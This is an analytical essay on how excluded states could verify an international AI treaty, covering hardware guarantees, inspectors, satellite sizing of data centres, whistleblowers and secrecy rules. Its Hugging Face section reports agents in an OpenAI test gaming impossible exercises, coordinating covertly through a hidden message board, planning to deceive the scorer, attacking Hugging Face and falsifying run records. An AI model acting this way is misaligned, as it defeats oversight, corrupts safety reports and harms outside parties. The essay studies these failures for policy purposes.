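Both research teams are more hopeful about what states could build than about what exists. Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts for a working paper that had not been peer reviewed. They found a plausible solution to every technical problem they identified, but they expect that a determined state could get around hardware-based checks until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart judge that most of the methods they examined need years of development, though they argue that inspectors with extensive physical access could often do without these methods.

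The studies also differ on what inspectors must watch. Baker and colleagues consider only work that uses thousands of chips for several months, which would exempt universities and small firms. Scher and Thiergart warn that a state could link many sites of around 5,000 chips to carry out one forbidden run, so inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small centres. If they are right, inspection will be more expensive and more intrusive, and more of the burden will fall on excluded states, whose data centres are mostly small.

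Even a perfect inspection would show only that A had followed the technical rule. A model can pass every agreed test and still be dangerous if the tests are poor, and Scher and Thiergart say the science of testing models is at an early stage.

### Devices inside the chips

Engineers have proposed building part of the inspection into the hardware. A "flexible hardware-enabled guarantee" is a secure processor attached to an AI chip that records or limits what the chip does. Scher and Thiergart estimated in late 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

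Excluded states would have to trust a device they had not designed. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that two rival blocs could each supply one processor, with the chip locking if the two disagree. Each bloc's processor would then block any backdoor in the other's, and countries outside both blocs could rely on the pair as long as the blocs didn't collude. They might collude in an exclusive regime, since both would be members and share an interest in holding everyone else back.

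Aarne and Petrie also want an international body to oversee production, with a representative of each major bloc in the factory and thorough tests on about one device in a thousand. At that rate, a state that slipped in 1,000 doctored devices would have a 63 per cent chance of being caught (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). With ten doctored devices, the chance is only 1 per cent. Random tests therefore protect fairly well against a secret training run, which needs many chips, but badly against the theft of a finished model, which may need only one doctored device.

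The club could also use the same hardware to control excluded states. If it can switch off a chip in A's data centre when A breaks the rules, it can switch off one in an excluded state's hospital during a trade dispute. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any such shutdown. An excluded state should ask for at least one of those parties to be from outside the club.

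### Choosing the inspectors

The port's government might want its own nationals on the inspection team. In Antarctica, observers work for the government that sends them, and a government with a grievance has a strong reason to inspect thoroughly. A will object that these inspectors could take its secrets home. This fear has some basis, since newspapers reported in 1999 that American intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. An excluded state's inspectors could also learn things that helped it build the systems the regime forbids.

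A neutral secretariat reduces this risk because its staff answer to the organisation and promise to keep what they see confidential. Nationals of excluded states can still serve on it. A Brazilian inspector could not report privately to Brasília, but her presence would make it harder for the club's members to agree to overlook something. However, the inspected state can often influence who comes. White-Horton and Lane describe how American staff check before each visit that the IAEA's inspector has US approval. An AI treaty could let the inspected state reject individual inspectors but require the secretariat to publish the number and nationalities of those rejected.

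A powerful state can also put pressure on a secretariat by having its director dismissed. In 2002 the United States led a successful campaign to dismiss the OPCW's first director-general, José Bustani, less than a year into his second four-year term. An international labour tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him damages, but he did not return. A director who can serve only one term, and whom the members can remove only for proven misconduct, would have less to fear from A.

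In September 2026, meanwhile, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, and committed Anthropic to doing this without waiting for others. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. An embedded evaluator could see much that a visiting inspector would miss, such as a model used internally months before its release, or engineers' worries about it.

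These pledges are voluntary, however, so they give no foreign government a right to choose the evaluators or read their findings. An evaluator that the company selects may also be reluctant to risk the company's goodwill. Britain's institute had no remedy when Anthropic launched a model without giving it the usual early access.

Excluded states could still build on the idea. The treaty could have the secretariat appoint the evaluators from a list of qualified people, pay them from a common fund and forbid the company to dismiss them. It could also require the evaluators to notify the secretariat of any serious accident on the day they learn of it. In the port case, an evaluator inside A's company might have known within hours that an agent had escaped, and could have warned the secretariat before A's engineers finished their investigation.

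### Who reads the findings

Inspectors will learn things that should stay confidential, such as the design of a model or the weak points of a building. Raw measurements can stay at the site, and the secretariat can keep the detailed reports. The excluded states need enough information to judge whether A kept its commitments. That is more than the IAEA's single sentence about the five nuclear-weapon states, but far less than the inspectors' notes.

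One year's published finding on A might be that it declared nine data centres, that inspectors visited four, that the chip counts matched at three, and that A refused them entry to one hall at the fourth. Publishing this would not help anyone build a model or attack a site. The port's government could ask A why it refused entry to that hall, and A's own legislators would have a reason to ask the same question.

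A would try to settle the matter of the locked hall quietly, and its allies on the governing board might help. The treaty could prevent this by setting a time limit, say 60 days, after which the secretariat must report any unresolved discrepancy to every party without needing the board's permission. Consensus gives powerful states an advantage at NPT conferences. Publication by default would reverse that advantage, because A would need other states' agreement to keep the finding secret.

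## Monitoring by outside researchers, journalists and civil society

Open-source monitoring is the study of a state's or company's activity from public or commercially available data, such as satellite images, building permits and company announcements. Newspapers, universities, campaigners and small governments can all do it without permission from the regime's members. For example, anyone can buy a satellite photograph of a state's data centres, but international inspectors can enter them only if that state has agreed to admit them.

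Monitoring with commercial satellite images also costs much less than running an intelligence service. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* puts the price of these images at roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. If the port's government wanted monthly images of A's nine declared data centres, each covering five square kilometres, it would pay $162,000 a year at $300 per square kilometre, plus the salaries of a few analysts.

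### Sizing a data centre from public evidence

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how a research organisation without inspection rights built a public database of large AI data centres. Epoch's analysts start with news reports, permits and company statements, which often give only a rough location. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images of the county and found a large patch of freshly cleared land. The buildings there matched an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. Rows of cooling fans, backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse.

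The analysts then date the construction. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites are coarse but frequent, so they show when builders clear the land and finish the roofs. Sharper commercial images show the equipment. It is harder to tell whether a finished building is running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, about a site in Inner Mongolia, relies on water vapour above the cooling towers, cars parked outside and the coloured streaks that spinning fans leave in an image. In March 2026 one building had its cooling towers but no vapour, and a crane still stood over it. Epoch AI did not count it as operational until May.

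The analysts can also estimate a data centre's power from its cooling equipment, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. They count the fans, measure their width, and estimate the cooling capacity with a model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. They then divide that capacity by a factor that accounts for heat from other equipment, which gives the power available to the computers. One Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model put its cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts (MW), close to the figure of about 212 MW calculated from the water flow listed in a permit, 144,480 gallons per minute.

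The last step turns power into computing capacity. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* covers a site in Texas where OpenAI uses chips owned by Oracle, and gives 103 MW of computer power for each of its eight buildings. The Nvidia chips in the first building are rated at about 1,200 watts each. Epoch AI's factor of 1.74, derived from the same type of server, covers the other equipment that the chips need:

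103,000,000 W ÷ (1,200 W × 1.74) ≈ 49,000 chips

Each chip can do about 2.5 times as many operations per second as an H100, an older Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit. The building therefore has the capacity of roughly 125,000 H100s, close to Epoch AI's figure of 127,000.

Epoch AI expects 80 per cent of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If analysts had estimated the 103 MW from images alone, the likely range would be 74 to 144 MW, or about 89,000 to 175,000 H100s. If a treaty limited each building to 100 MW, that estimate could not show that A had broken the limit, but it would be strong evidence that A had broken a 50 MW limit.

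A wrong guess about a data center's chips can distort an estimate of its computing capacity more than a wrong guess about its power. By Epoch AI's figures, each megawatt supports about 1,240 H100-equivalents at Abilene and about 480 at Huawei's site. An analyst who assumed that a building full of Huawei chips held Nvidia chips would overstate its capacity by a factor of about 2.6.

### Mistakes and missing sites

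The Abilene figures are less independent than they look. Oracle said in September 2026 that six finished buildings represented 618 MW, which is exactly 103 MW per building. But the 103 MW figure originally came from Crusoe, the site's developer, so Oracle's total supports Crusoe's figure and does not test anyone's reading of the images.

Epoch AI checked its cooling model against other evidence, and the model's results were between 77 and 118 per cent of the reference values. However, the analysts had tuned the model using the same reference data, so it may be less accurate for unfamiliar buildings. They had already made one large error at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, where they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size.

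Forecasts add another source of error. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) forecast that Abilene would reach one gigawatt of total power in July 2026. Epoch AI later estimated that only four of the site's eight buildings were running that July, and that the site passed one gigawatt around November. A government that treated the forecast as an observation would have accused the company of running machines it had not yet switched on.

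The larger problem is that the database is incomplete. It began with 13 American sites and had grown to 86 by September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. In early December it covered an estimated 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 30 to 79 per cent. Many smaller data centres may be missing, and some large ones are hard to measure because their cooling fans are not visible from above. Outsiders would probably find A's tenth data centre if it were a new gigawatt campus, but they could easily miss the same chips spread over twenty ordinary buildings. That is one reason Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for hidden sites.

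Outside analysts can count data centres accurately and still dispute a state's report by mistake, because the two may define a data centre differently. Epoch AI generally treats buildings less than 10 kilometres apart as one data centre if they share an owner or operator. If A's report used a different rule, outside analysts might announce a missing site that A had declared as part of another.

### Counting bombs without inspectors

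Researchers have long used similar reasoning on nuclear programmes. A reactor that makes bomb material produces roughly one gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat output. If images suggest that a 20-megawatt reactor ran for 300 days, researchers can estimate that it made about 6 kilograms, roughly enough for one bomb. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, whose members come from states with and without nuclear weapons, publishes estimates of national stocks.

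Open Nuclear Network, a research group in Vienna, worked with British and American institutes on a multi-year study of North Korea, where inspectors have had no access for nearly two decades. The researchers compared how much bomb material the country could produce with how many warheads it could make from it. They could study reactors and known enrichment sites fairly well, but warhead production and storage were much harder to observe. The UN disarmament office helped them present the results at UN headquarters during the 2026 review conference. An AI secretariat could give outside researchers the same platform, though hosting a study of a member state would be politically harder than hosting one of North Korea.

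Independent counts of nuclear warheads can be very accurate when a government publishes a lot. Before the United States disclosed the size of its stockpile in 2010, analysts at the Federation of American Scientists had estimated it at about 5,100 warheads, within 13 of the official figure. China publishes far less, which leaves more room for error. In 2011 a Georgetown University project led by a former Pentagon official suggested that China might have as many as 3,000 warheads, while most specialists thought it had a few hundred. Critics traced the high figure to unreliable internet posts.

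### What happened after publication

Findings by private groups have set off official investigations. In August 2002 an exiled Iranian opposition group announced that Iran was building a secret nuclear site at Natanz. In December an American research institute published satellite images of the site and identified it as a probable uranium enrichment plant. IAEA officials visited in February 2003. The opposition group may have got its information from an intelligence service rather than discovering the site itself. In 2015 the same group wrongly claimed that there was another nuclear site near Tehran. Open-source analysts found that its photograph of a heavy security door came from an Iranian safe company's website.

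Iran was a restricted state that inspectors were already entitled to question, whereas China is a privileged one. In 2021 American researchers found more than a hundred missile silos under construction in the desert near Yumen, and other researchers soon found a second field near Hami. These discoveries changed the debate abroad about China's arsenal but did not stop China from building.

In one AI case, images taken by outsiders helped to change a company's conduct. Elon Musk's company xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. The Federation of American Scientists reports that photographs taken from a hired aeroplane had shown 35 by April 2025. After public complaints, xAI began to dismantle the extra turbines. A satellite image from October showed 12, fewer than the 15 permanent turbines it was by then permitted to run.

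The campaigners in Memphis had advantages that the port's government lacks. They could point to an exact legal limit, local authorities had power over the company, and the people breathing the exhaust lived nearby. They could also fly over the site, whereas the port's government would violate A's airspace if it sent an aeroplane over A.

Other findings have embarrassed companies but had no clear effect on what they did. In April 2025 the developer Khazna announced that it had completed the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. An image from earlier that month showed that the foundations were unfinished, although Khazna may have meant something different by "steel structures". When Musk announced that a second xAI site, Colossus 2, had reached one gigawatt, Epoch AI published an image that suggested the site had only about 350 megawatts of cooling, according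 to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*.

These companies were exaggerating, or at least speaking too soon, because large data centres impress customers and investors. A state that breaks a treaty would instead want to hide its data centres. It could stop publishing permits, tell companies to say nothing and put the cooling equipment under a roof. Analysts' accuracy today is therefore a poor guide to how well they would do against such a state.

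### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Satellite images could not have shown how this came about. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. The most detailed independent account came in August from two researchers at METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research.

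*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an OpenAI test of tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of exercises that require an agent to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code. Some exercises were accidentally impossible, and many of the agents assigned to them started looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but they all installed software through the same internal store. One agent set up a message board by creating folders in the store's cache.

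About 1,200 agents used the board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they found a way to generate the hidden codes without doing the exercises. They wrongly assumed that the scoring system would also read the record of each run to check how the agent got the code, so hundreds of them worked together on ways to deceive it. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scoring worked.

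The investigators also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the records evaluated. The falsifications they saw were small, but even small ones matter for any treaty that relies on accident reports. If an agent can alter the record of what it did, A could unknowingly file an inaccurate report. The secretariat would need logs that the agents cannot change.

The study depended on OpenAI's consent, so it was not monitoring from outside. The three researchers worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits. The company gave them about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, and when they pointed out gaps, it invited them back and gave them more data. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The records were so long that the researchers had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

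OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered. The investigation excluded earlier incidents during training, the company's own inquiry and its planned remedies. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the terms, and it allowed only thirty quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in the private version. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where noted in the report. They stand by their findings but admit that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their drafting and editing decisions.

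Under similar terms, A's company could invite researchers to study the escaped agent but not the company's own response. The researchers could then explain how the agent reached the port's network, but the port's government would still need to know why A waited until day 24 to report it.

A commenter on the LessWrong post of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* wanted a neutral investigator with access like that of the US transport safety board, and legislation to require it if companies refuse. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has made a similar request. It wants independent researchers to lead or review inquiries into the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. By then, METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers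 defied their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results.

Victims are a better source for outsiders than invited guests because victims can publish without anyone's consent. Hugging Face had records of the attack on its systems, and the port's government would have the port's network logs. If the governments of several damaged ports compared logs, they might identify a common culprit before A reported anything.

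### Who controls the pictures

Images can help to check the entries in A's annual report on the number of large data centres and the sites under construction. They reveal almost nothing about how many frontier systems A has, what its army does with them or how they performed in safety tests. A model's weights, the numbers that a company sets through training, fit on a few portable drives. The user of a building can also be uncertain. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists Google DeepMind as that site's user but marks this as speculative.

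Governments can also cut off access to satellite images. American law lets the government restrict what US satellite companies collect and sell. A law signed in 1996 stopped them from selling images of Israel sharper than those available from foreign competitors. In 2001 the US military bought exclusive rights to one company's detailed images of Afghanistan during the war there. In March 2025 Washington temporarily suspended Ukraine's access to commercial images supplied through a US government programme. The two countries were partners but were in a political quarrel at the time.

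An exclusive AI regime would give its members a new reason to use such powers, which they could justify as protection against sabotage. Excluded states would be safer if they bought satellite images from companies in several countries. Airbus, one of Epoch AI's suppliers, is European, and Sentinel-2 images are free, though too coarse to show individual cooling fans. These European sources would offer less protection if European governments joined the regime.

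The analysts are concentrated in much the same places as the satellite operators. Epoch AI and METR are American, and the North Korea study drew on institutes in London, California and Vienna. Some excluded states already have relevant expertise, however. Brazil's space research institute has tracked forest clearing by satellite since 1988, and cleared land is often the first visible sign of a new data centre. But Brazil's president dismissed the institute's director in 2019 after disputing its deforestation figures. A monitoring centre funded by several excluded states would be harder for one government to silence, and A could not end it by pressuring only one of them.

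### Whistleblowers

Employees can report violations that satellites cannot detect, such as a forbidden training run in a declared building. Baker and colleagues list a well-designed whistleblower programme as one of six methods that could each verify compliance on its own. The programme's success depends on how many people know about the breach and how loyal they are.

Suppose each person who knows about a secret AI model has a 1 per cent chance per year of reporting it, independently of the others. With 500 people, the chance of at least one report in a year is about 99 per cent, but with 20 it is about 18 per cent. Assuming independence overstates the chance of a report, since one arrest can frighten everybody at once. Automation could lower the chance further, because far fewer people would have to know about the model if AI agents did most of the work on it.

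In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear site, gave a British newspaper photographs from inside it. His evidence led experts to conclude that Israel had far more warheads than most people had thought. Israeli agents seized him in Rome, and he spent 18 years in prison. Despite the disclosure, Israel, which never joined the NPT, still neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons.

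An AI engineer who reported to a foreign government would face a similar risk. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects certain employees who report a catastrophic danger inside their company or to American authorities, but it gives them no right to tell a foreign government. The engineer's own government may also treat such a report as espionage, sometimes with reason, because documents that reveal the danger could also reveal how to build the model.

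Baker and colleagues favour confidential reports on narrowly defined subjects, which would partly meet that objection. An AI treaty could make the secretariat a lawful recipient of reports about breaches and serious accidents, and require every member to protect the people who make them. The engineer would not have to hand over any code, because a message on the second day that an agent had escaped and reached a foreign port would be enough for the secretariat to ask A what had happened.

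## Openness and the danger of spreading capabilities

Openness poses a dilemma for an exclusive regime because some facts that would let outsiders judge the privileged states would also help someone build or steal what the regime restricts. An engineer can warn the secretariat that an AI agent has escaped without revealing anything that would help someone build another. Sharing the agent's code is riskier. The port's government might want to read it to learn whether A's company had been careless, but anyone who got a copy could run the agent or improve it.

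State A could give two other reasons for silence. One is that a fact may expose a military weakness. For example, naming the power station that supplies the data centre running A's air defences could show an enemy what to attack. The other is that a fact may embarrass A, as the date of a late accident report does. Spreading dangerous capabilities or exposing military weaknesses could get people hurt, so either risk can justify secrecy. Embarrassment is not a good enough reason, because holding a state to account always risks embarrassing it.

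The same document can reveal a state's military weakness and also embarrass it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) quotes British papers from the early 1930s, when Britain was resisting international inspection of its armed forces. Its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which an enemy could have exploited. The navy's minister also feared that France would see how little Britain's promise to defend it was worth. Keeping the shortage secret protected Britain from its enemies, but it also misled an ally that was relying on it.

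### What to publish, to whom and when

An AI treaty could sort information by how much it helps outsiders judge the regime and how much harm its release could do. The ratings below are rough.

| Information | Value for oversight | Hazard | Who could receive it, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and reasons | High | Low | Everyone, on adoption |
| Totals of computing power | High | Low for national totals, higher for site layouts | Everyone, once a year; inspectors see each site |
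| Incident notices | High | Low without the technical cause | Affected states at once, everyone within days |
| Results of dangerous-capability tests | High | Medium | Everyone sees the overall result before release; cleared readers see the full report |
| Details of vulnerabilities | Low for judging A, high for self-defence | Very high until repaired | Whoever can repair the flaw, at once; everyone after the repair or a deadline |
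| Training methods and model weights | Low if trusted evaluators can test the model | Very high | Evaluators test the model where it is; nobody takes a copy |

Detail can make a harmless disclosure dangerous. Export-control groups publish their lists of restricted goods without much risk, but an exact description of what a model's filters block would help people get round them. A test result showing that a model gives real help with making a pathogen is a useful warning, but a list of the steps at which it beat the experts is closer to a set of instructions. Thieves could learn which model to steal from even the bare result, so A should secure the model before publishing it.

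Software companies already disclose vulnerabilities in stages. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. Anthropic had the same good reason to withhold the details of unrepaired flaws that Mythos found. That reason does not apply to the number of severe or repaired flaws, which outsiders could use to judge how exposed they are without revealing to attackers where to look.

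### Why verification can expose too much

Two rivals would both save money if they agreed to arm less, but such agreements are rare. Coe and Vaynman argue that the obstacle is what inspectors would see besides any cheating. The usual explanation is fear of cheating, but they argue that enough inspection would expose it.

In their model, one state might secretly build a weapon while its rival watches. Leaving aside the discount on future gains, the first state will keep the deal if

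[s + d(1 − s)] × R ≥ s × G − k

Here *s* is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and *d* is the chance that monitoring detects a programme that doesn't succeed. *R* is the most that the rival can offer as a reward for compliance, *G* is the gain from a finished weapon and *k* is the cost of trying. The state loses its reward if the rival detects the programme or if the programme succeeds, because a finished weapon soon becomes known. With invented values of 0.2 for *s*, 30 for *R*, 100 for *G* and 2 for *k*, the condition becomes 6 + 24*d* ≥ 18, so monitoring must have at least a 50 per cent chance of detecting an unsuccessful programme.

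Better monitoring also reveals more about the state's defences to its rival. Suppose a deal requires at least a 50 per cent chance of detecting cheating, but inspections with more than a 40 per cent chance would reveal so much that the rival would do better to attack. No level of inspection then satisfies both sides. If a new instrument raises that ceiling to 70 per cent, any level between 50 and 70 per cent works. The model also implies that if inspections revealed nothing except cheating, the two sides could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

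Iraq shows how a state with little to hide may still refuse inspectors. It had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct some visits. Almost all of these were to sites such as presidential palaces and the Special Security Office, which had concealed the weapons programmes and also guarded Saddam Hussein. The United States was meanwhile helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and in captured recordings he and his officials discussed whether the inspections endangered the regime. American officials read the refusals as evidence of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that if Iraq had not faced this trade-off between proving it had disarmed and protecting the regime, it would have admitted the inspectors and there would have been no war in 2003. Their claim about the inspectors is easier to believe than their claim about the war, because a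 1998 American law had made it official policy to support removing Saddam whether or not he disarmed.

States agreed to arms limits more easily when they could check compliance without on-site inspections. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build in open yards where spies and reporters could count them. They failed to limit armies and air forces because reservists were hard to tell from regular soldiers, and commercial aircraft from military ones.

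In talks with the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s, the United States first proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, then realised that it could not accept them itself. It later proposed a narrower measure, monitoring one missile factory with a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type but not how the permitted missiles worked. Soviet leaders concluded that their generals opposed inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence. They could sign the treaty once they had distinguished disclosures that would be embarrassing from those that would be dangerous.

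Frontier AI makes the trade-off worse because model files are small, the same chips can run military and civilian work, and a data centre may hold a company's trade secrets alongside a government's. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, describe a related difficulty: almost all technology has civilian uses that states don't want to restrict. A limit on computing power should be easier to check than a limit on what models can do, because inspectors can count chips without reading code. A could also keep its military work in separate buildings, though outsiders would then want to know what happened there.

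Coe and Vaynman write about rivals that might attack each other. The port's government is unlikely to attack A, but it could leak what it learned, sell it, or lose it to hackers. If forty excluded states receive the same report, A will judge the risk by the least careful of them.

### Intelligence in a vault

A state's rivals may know about a breach that inspectors have missed and still say nothing. Carnegie and Carson's *Secrets in Global Governance* explains this silence as a disclosure dilemma. Publishing the evidence can get the violator punished (an "incrimination benefit"), but it can also show the violator how it was found out, so that it changes its behaviour (an "adaptation cost"). When Germany released drone photographs of mass graves in the former Yugoslavia, it alerted Serbian leaders, who were then able to destroy the graves and scatter the evidence.

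Removing the sensitive parts of the evidence rarely helps, because what remains may be too vague for a court, and other governments have little reason to believe an interested party that won't show its evidence. Carnegie and Carson therefore want international bodies to receive the evidence in private, have their own experts check it, and publish only their conclusions. After the war crimes tribunal for Yugoslavia adopted rules to protect confidential material, the United States supplied intelligence that helped prosecutors indict the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević. By Carnegie and Carson's count, almost half of international organisations have some procedure of this kind.

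The nuclear evidence in *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) concerns the IAEA, which began accepting member states' intelligence about one another after the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in the early 1990s. Carnegie and Carson find that states shared more intelligence as the agency got better at protecting it, and that the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. It is hard to isolate the effect of better protection, because the end of the Cold War, which they think made the agency's reforms possible, may also have given some governments reasons to share more or to abandon nuclear programmes.

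Secrecy also gives influence to whoever supplies the secret information. Ethics & International Affairs' *Briefly Noted* (2021), a review of the book, points out that the United States shares more intelligence with the IAEA than anyone else, and that the agency has scrutinised Iran more closely than Pakistan, an American ally. Part of that difference arises because Pakistan never joined the NPT, so inspectors have fewer rights there. Ordinary member states can also lose track of what the experts are doing. Hibbs (2012), in *Intel Inside*, complained that specialists had been changing the IAEA's inspection system for a decade without explaining it to them. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, nonetheless considers intelligence sharing critical to arms control, despite the risks to both the spies and the inspectors.

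A vault contains only the evidence that someone deposits, which is a problem for excluded states. A state won't submit evidence against itself, and its allies seldom will, though a rival might. The secretariat could reveal any bias without exposing sources by publishing how many tips it received, which countries they concerned and how many its experts confirmed or rejected. If every tip in five years concerned a country outside the regime, excluded states would have good grounds to complain.

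### Answers without secrets

An information barrier is a device that measures something secret and shows only an agreed answer, often a green or red light. The missile factory's sensor did roughly this, and the engineers of the Trilateral Initiative wanted to do the same for bomb material. The host must be sure that the device contains no hidden transmitter, and the inspector must be sure that the light isn't always green. To check both, they can build several identical devices, choose one at random to use, and take the others apart.

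Under managed access, inspectors enter the building, but the host may cover or remove what they don't need to see. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a state facing a challenge inspection to put away papers, cover equipment and log off computers. The state must then make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the hidden items aren't part of a violation. In an AI data centre, the host could cover the screens while inspectors counted chips.

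Zero-knowledge methods are mathematical procedures that prove a statement without revealing anything else. For example, a woman with a red ball and a green ball, otherwise identical, can prove to a colour-blind friend that they differ. He hides the balls behind his back, either swaps them or leaves them as they were, and shows them again, and she says whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she would have to guess, and her chance of being right twenty times in a row would be about one in a million. After twenty correct answers he is convinced that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which is red. A company could in principle prove facts about a training run this way, but the proof takes far more computing than the original calculation and covers only the run that the company chose to submit.

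Scher and Thiergart suggest that an AI system trusted by both sides could also confirm complex claims by examining a model and reporting only the result. They warn that this depends on favourable progress in AI. In the Hugging Face case, investigators found that the AI agents helping them read the records were often unreliable, so an AI inspector's work would also need to be checked.

Where a machine can't give the answer, the treaty could let excluded states nominate a few readers, who would pass a security check, study the full test reports in a guarded room and publish answers to agreed questions. This would close a gap that Carnegie and Carson identify in intelligence sharing, where governments show raw evidence to a few governments they trust but need the votes of others. Someone has to approve the readers, however, and A should not be able to reject one candidate after another. People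 at home would also have to place a great deal of trust in a reader who says only "I am satisfied".

Aggregate figures don't require such trust, but a rival can subtract one year's totals from the next to infer details about individual sites. If a state reports 900,000 chips at nine sites one year and a million at ten sites the next, a rival can guess that the new site holds about 100,000. Publishing the totals in ranges, or a year late, would make that guess less reliable without hiding the state's overall growth.

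### Proving that no training run broke the limit

Suppose the treaty forbids training runs above 10 million chip-hours. A says its largest run used 8 million and wants to prove it without revealing the model.

A divides the run into 1,000 segments of 8,000 chip-hours and saves a snapshot of the model at the end of each. It sends the secretariat a digital fingerprint of every snapshot, and of the code and data. A fingerprint is a short string of characters computed from a file. Nobody can rebuild the file from it, but if A later alters the file, the fingerprint will no longer match.

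After the run, the secretariat picks 20 segments at random and repeats them in a data centre that both sides have secured. The machines there check the fingerprints, report whether each segment matched A's snapshot and how long it took, and then erase A's files. The reruns use 160,000 chip-hours, or 2 per cent of the original run. If A had faked 100 of the segments, the sample would have about an 88 per cent chance of including at least one, but if A had faked only 20, the chance would be about one in three.

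A could defeat the lottery more simply by training a model in secret for 5 million chip-hours and using it as the starting point of the declared run, for a true total of 13 million. Training normally starts from random numbers, so the secretariat should supply those numbers and always check the first segment. It must also add up the chip-hours of runs when one continues another.

The rest of A's chips might still have done something forbidden, so Scher and Thiergart favour limiting the connections between them. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast internal links but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link can carry a model's answers to customers but not the much larger volume of data that groups exchange when they train a model together. One isolated group running all year would use about 1.1 million chip-hours, so it would need almost nine years to reach the limit. Inspectors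 could check the wiring without seeing any code, but new training methods that need less communication would make this restriction less effective.

The port's government would then learn that A's largest run used 8 million chip-hours, that 20 segments out of 20 matched, and that inspectors had checked the links on the other chips, none of which describes the model. Even if rivals could agree on a data centre to trust, part of the method is still unproven. AI chips don't always give exactly the same result twice, so the machines must allow for small differences, and a state could try to hide cheating within that margin. Baker and colleagues also say that detecting code and data designed to fool a partial rerun is an open problem.

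### Judging secrecy claims

Excluded states will object that A can call anything dangerous, and past cases support them. In 1953 the US Supreme Court let the air force withhold its report on a bomber crash from the widows of three civilians killed in it, though no judge had read the report. When the report became public decades later, it described poor maintenance and contained little about the secret equipment on board. A later court still accepted that details of the aircraft might have been sensitive at the time. Carnegie and Carson describe a trade dispute in which South Korea refused to reveal its shipbuilders' costs, and the European Union could not tell whether South Korea was protecting the companies or hiding a breach.

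In AI, the party keeping a secret usually decides for itself whether the secrecy is justified. OpenAI did so with the independent report on the Hugging Face attack, and the American government did so when it suspended foreigners' access to Anthropic's models.

A neutral judge could read the disputed material in private. In 1997, after Croatia refused to hand over documents on grounds of national security, the Yugoslav tribunal's appeals judges held that a state could not justify a refusal simply by invoking security, but that a single judge might examine the documents behind closed doors. This is the best way to tell whether releasing the material would be dangerous or merely embarrassing. But it is slow, and a judge who doesn't understand AI may defer to A's engineers, so the judge would need technical staff whom A does not employ.

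Putting the burden of proof on whoever withholds information has fewer drawbacks. When Brazil accused Canada of subsidising its aircraft industry, Canada held back much of its information, some of which might have helped to clear it. The appeal judges of the World Trade Organization ruled in 1999 that a panel may draw an unfavourable conclusion from such a refusal, though they let stand the panel's decision not to do so in this case. A rule like this discourages withholding. But Iraq's refusals had an explanation other than hidden weapons, so the penalty should stop short of a finding of guilt. If A won't provide evidence for an entry in its annual report, the secretariat could mark the entry "unverified" and withhold some benefit until A does.

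Expiry dates on secrecy take effect without anyone having to judge a case or draw an inference. They suit information whose danger lies in helping competitors, because competitors catch up. OpenAI held back the largest version of its language model GPT-2 in February 2019, citing the risk of misuse. It released larger versions in stages and published the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Some information, such as a model's instructions for making a pathogen, stays dangerous however old it gets. A single deadline for everything would therefore either release such information while it is still dangerous or keep the rest secret for too long to be useful.

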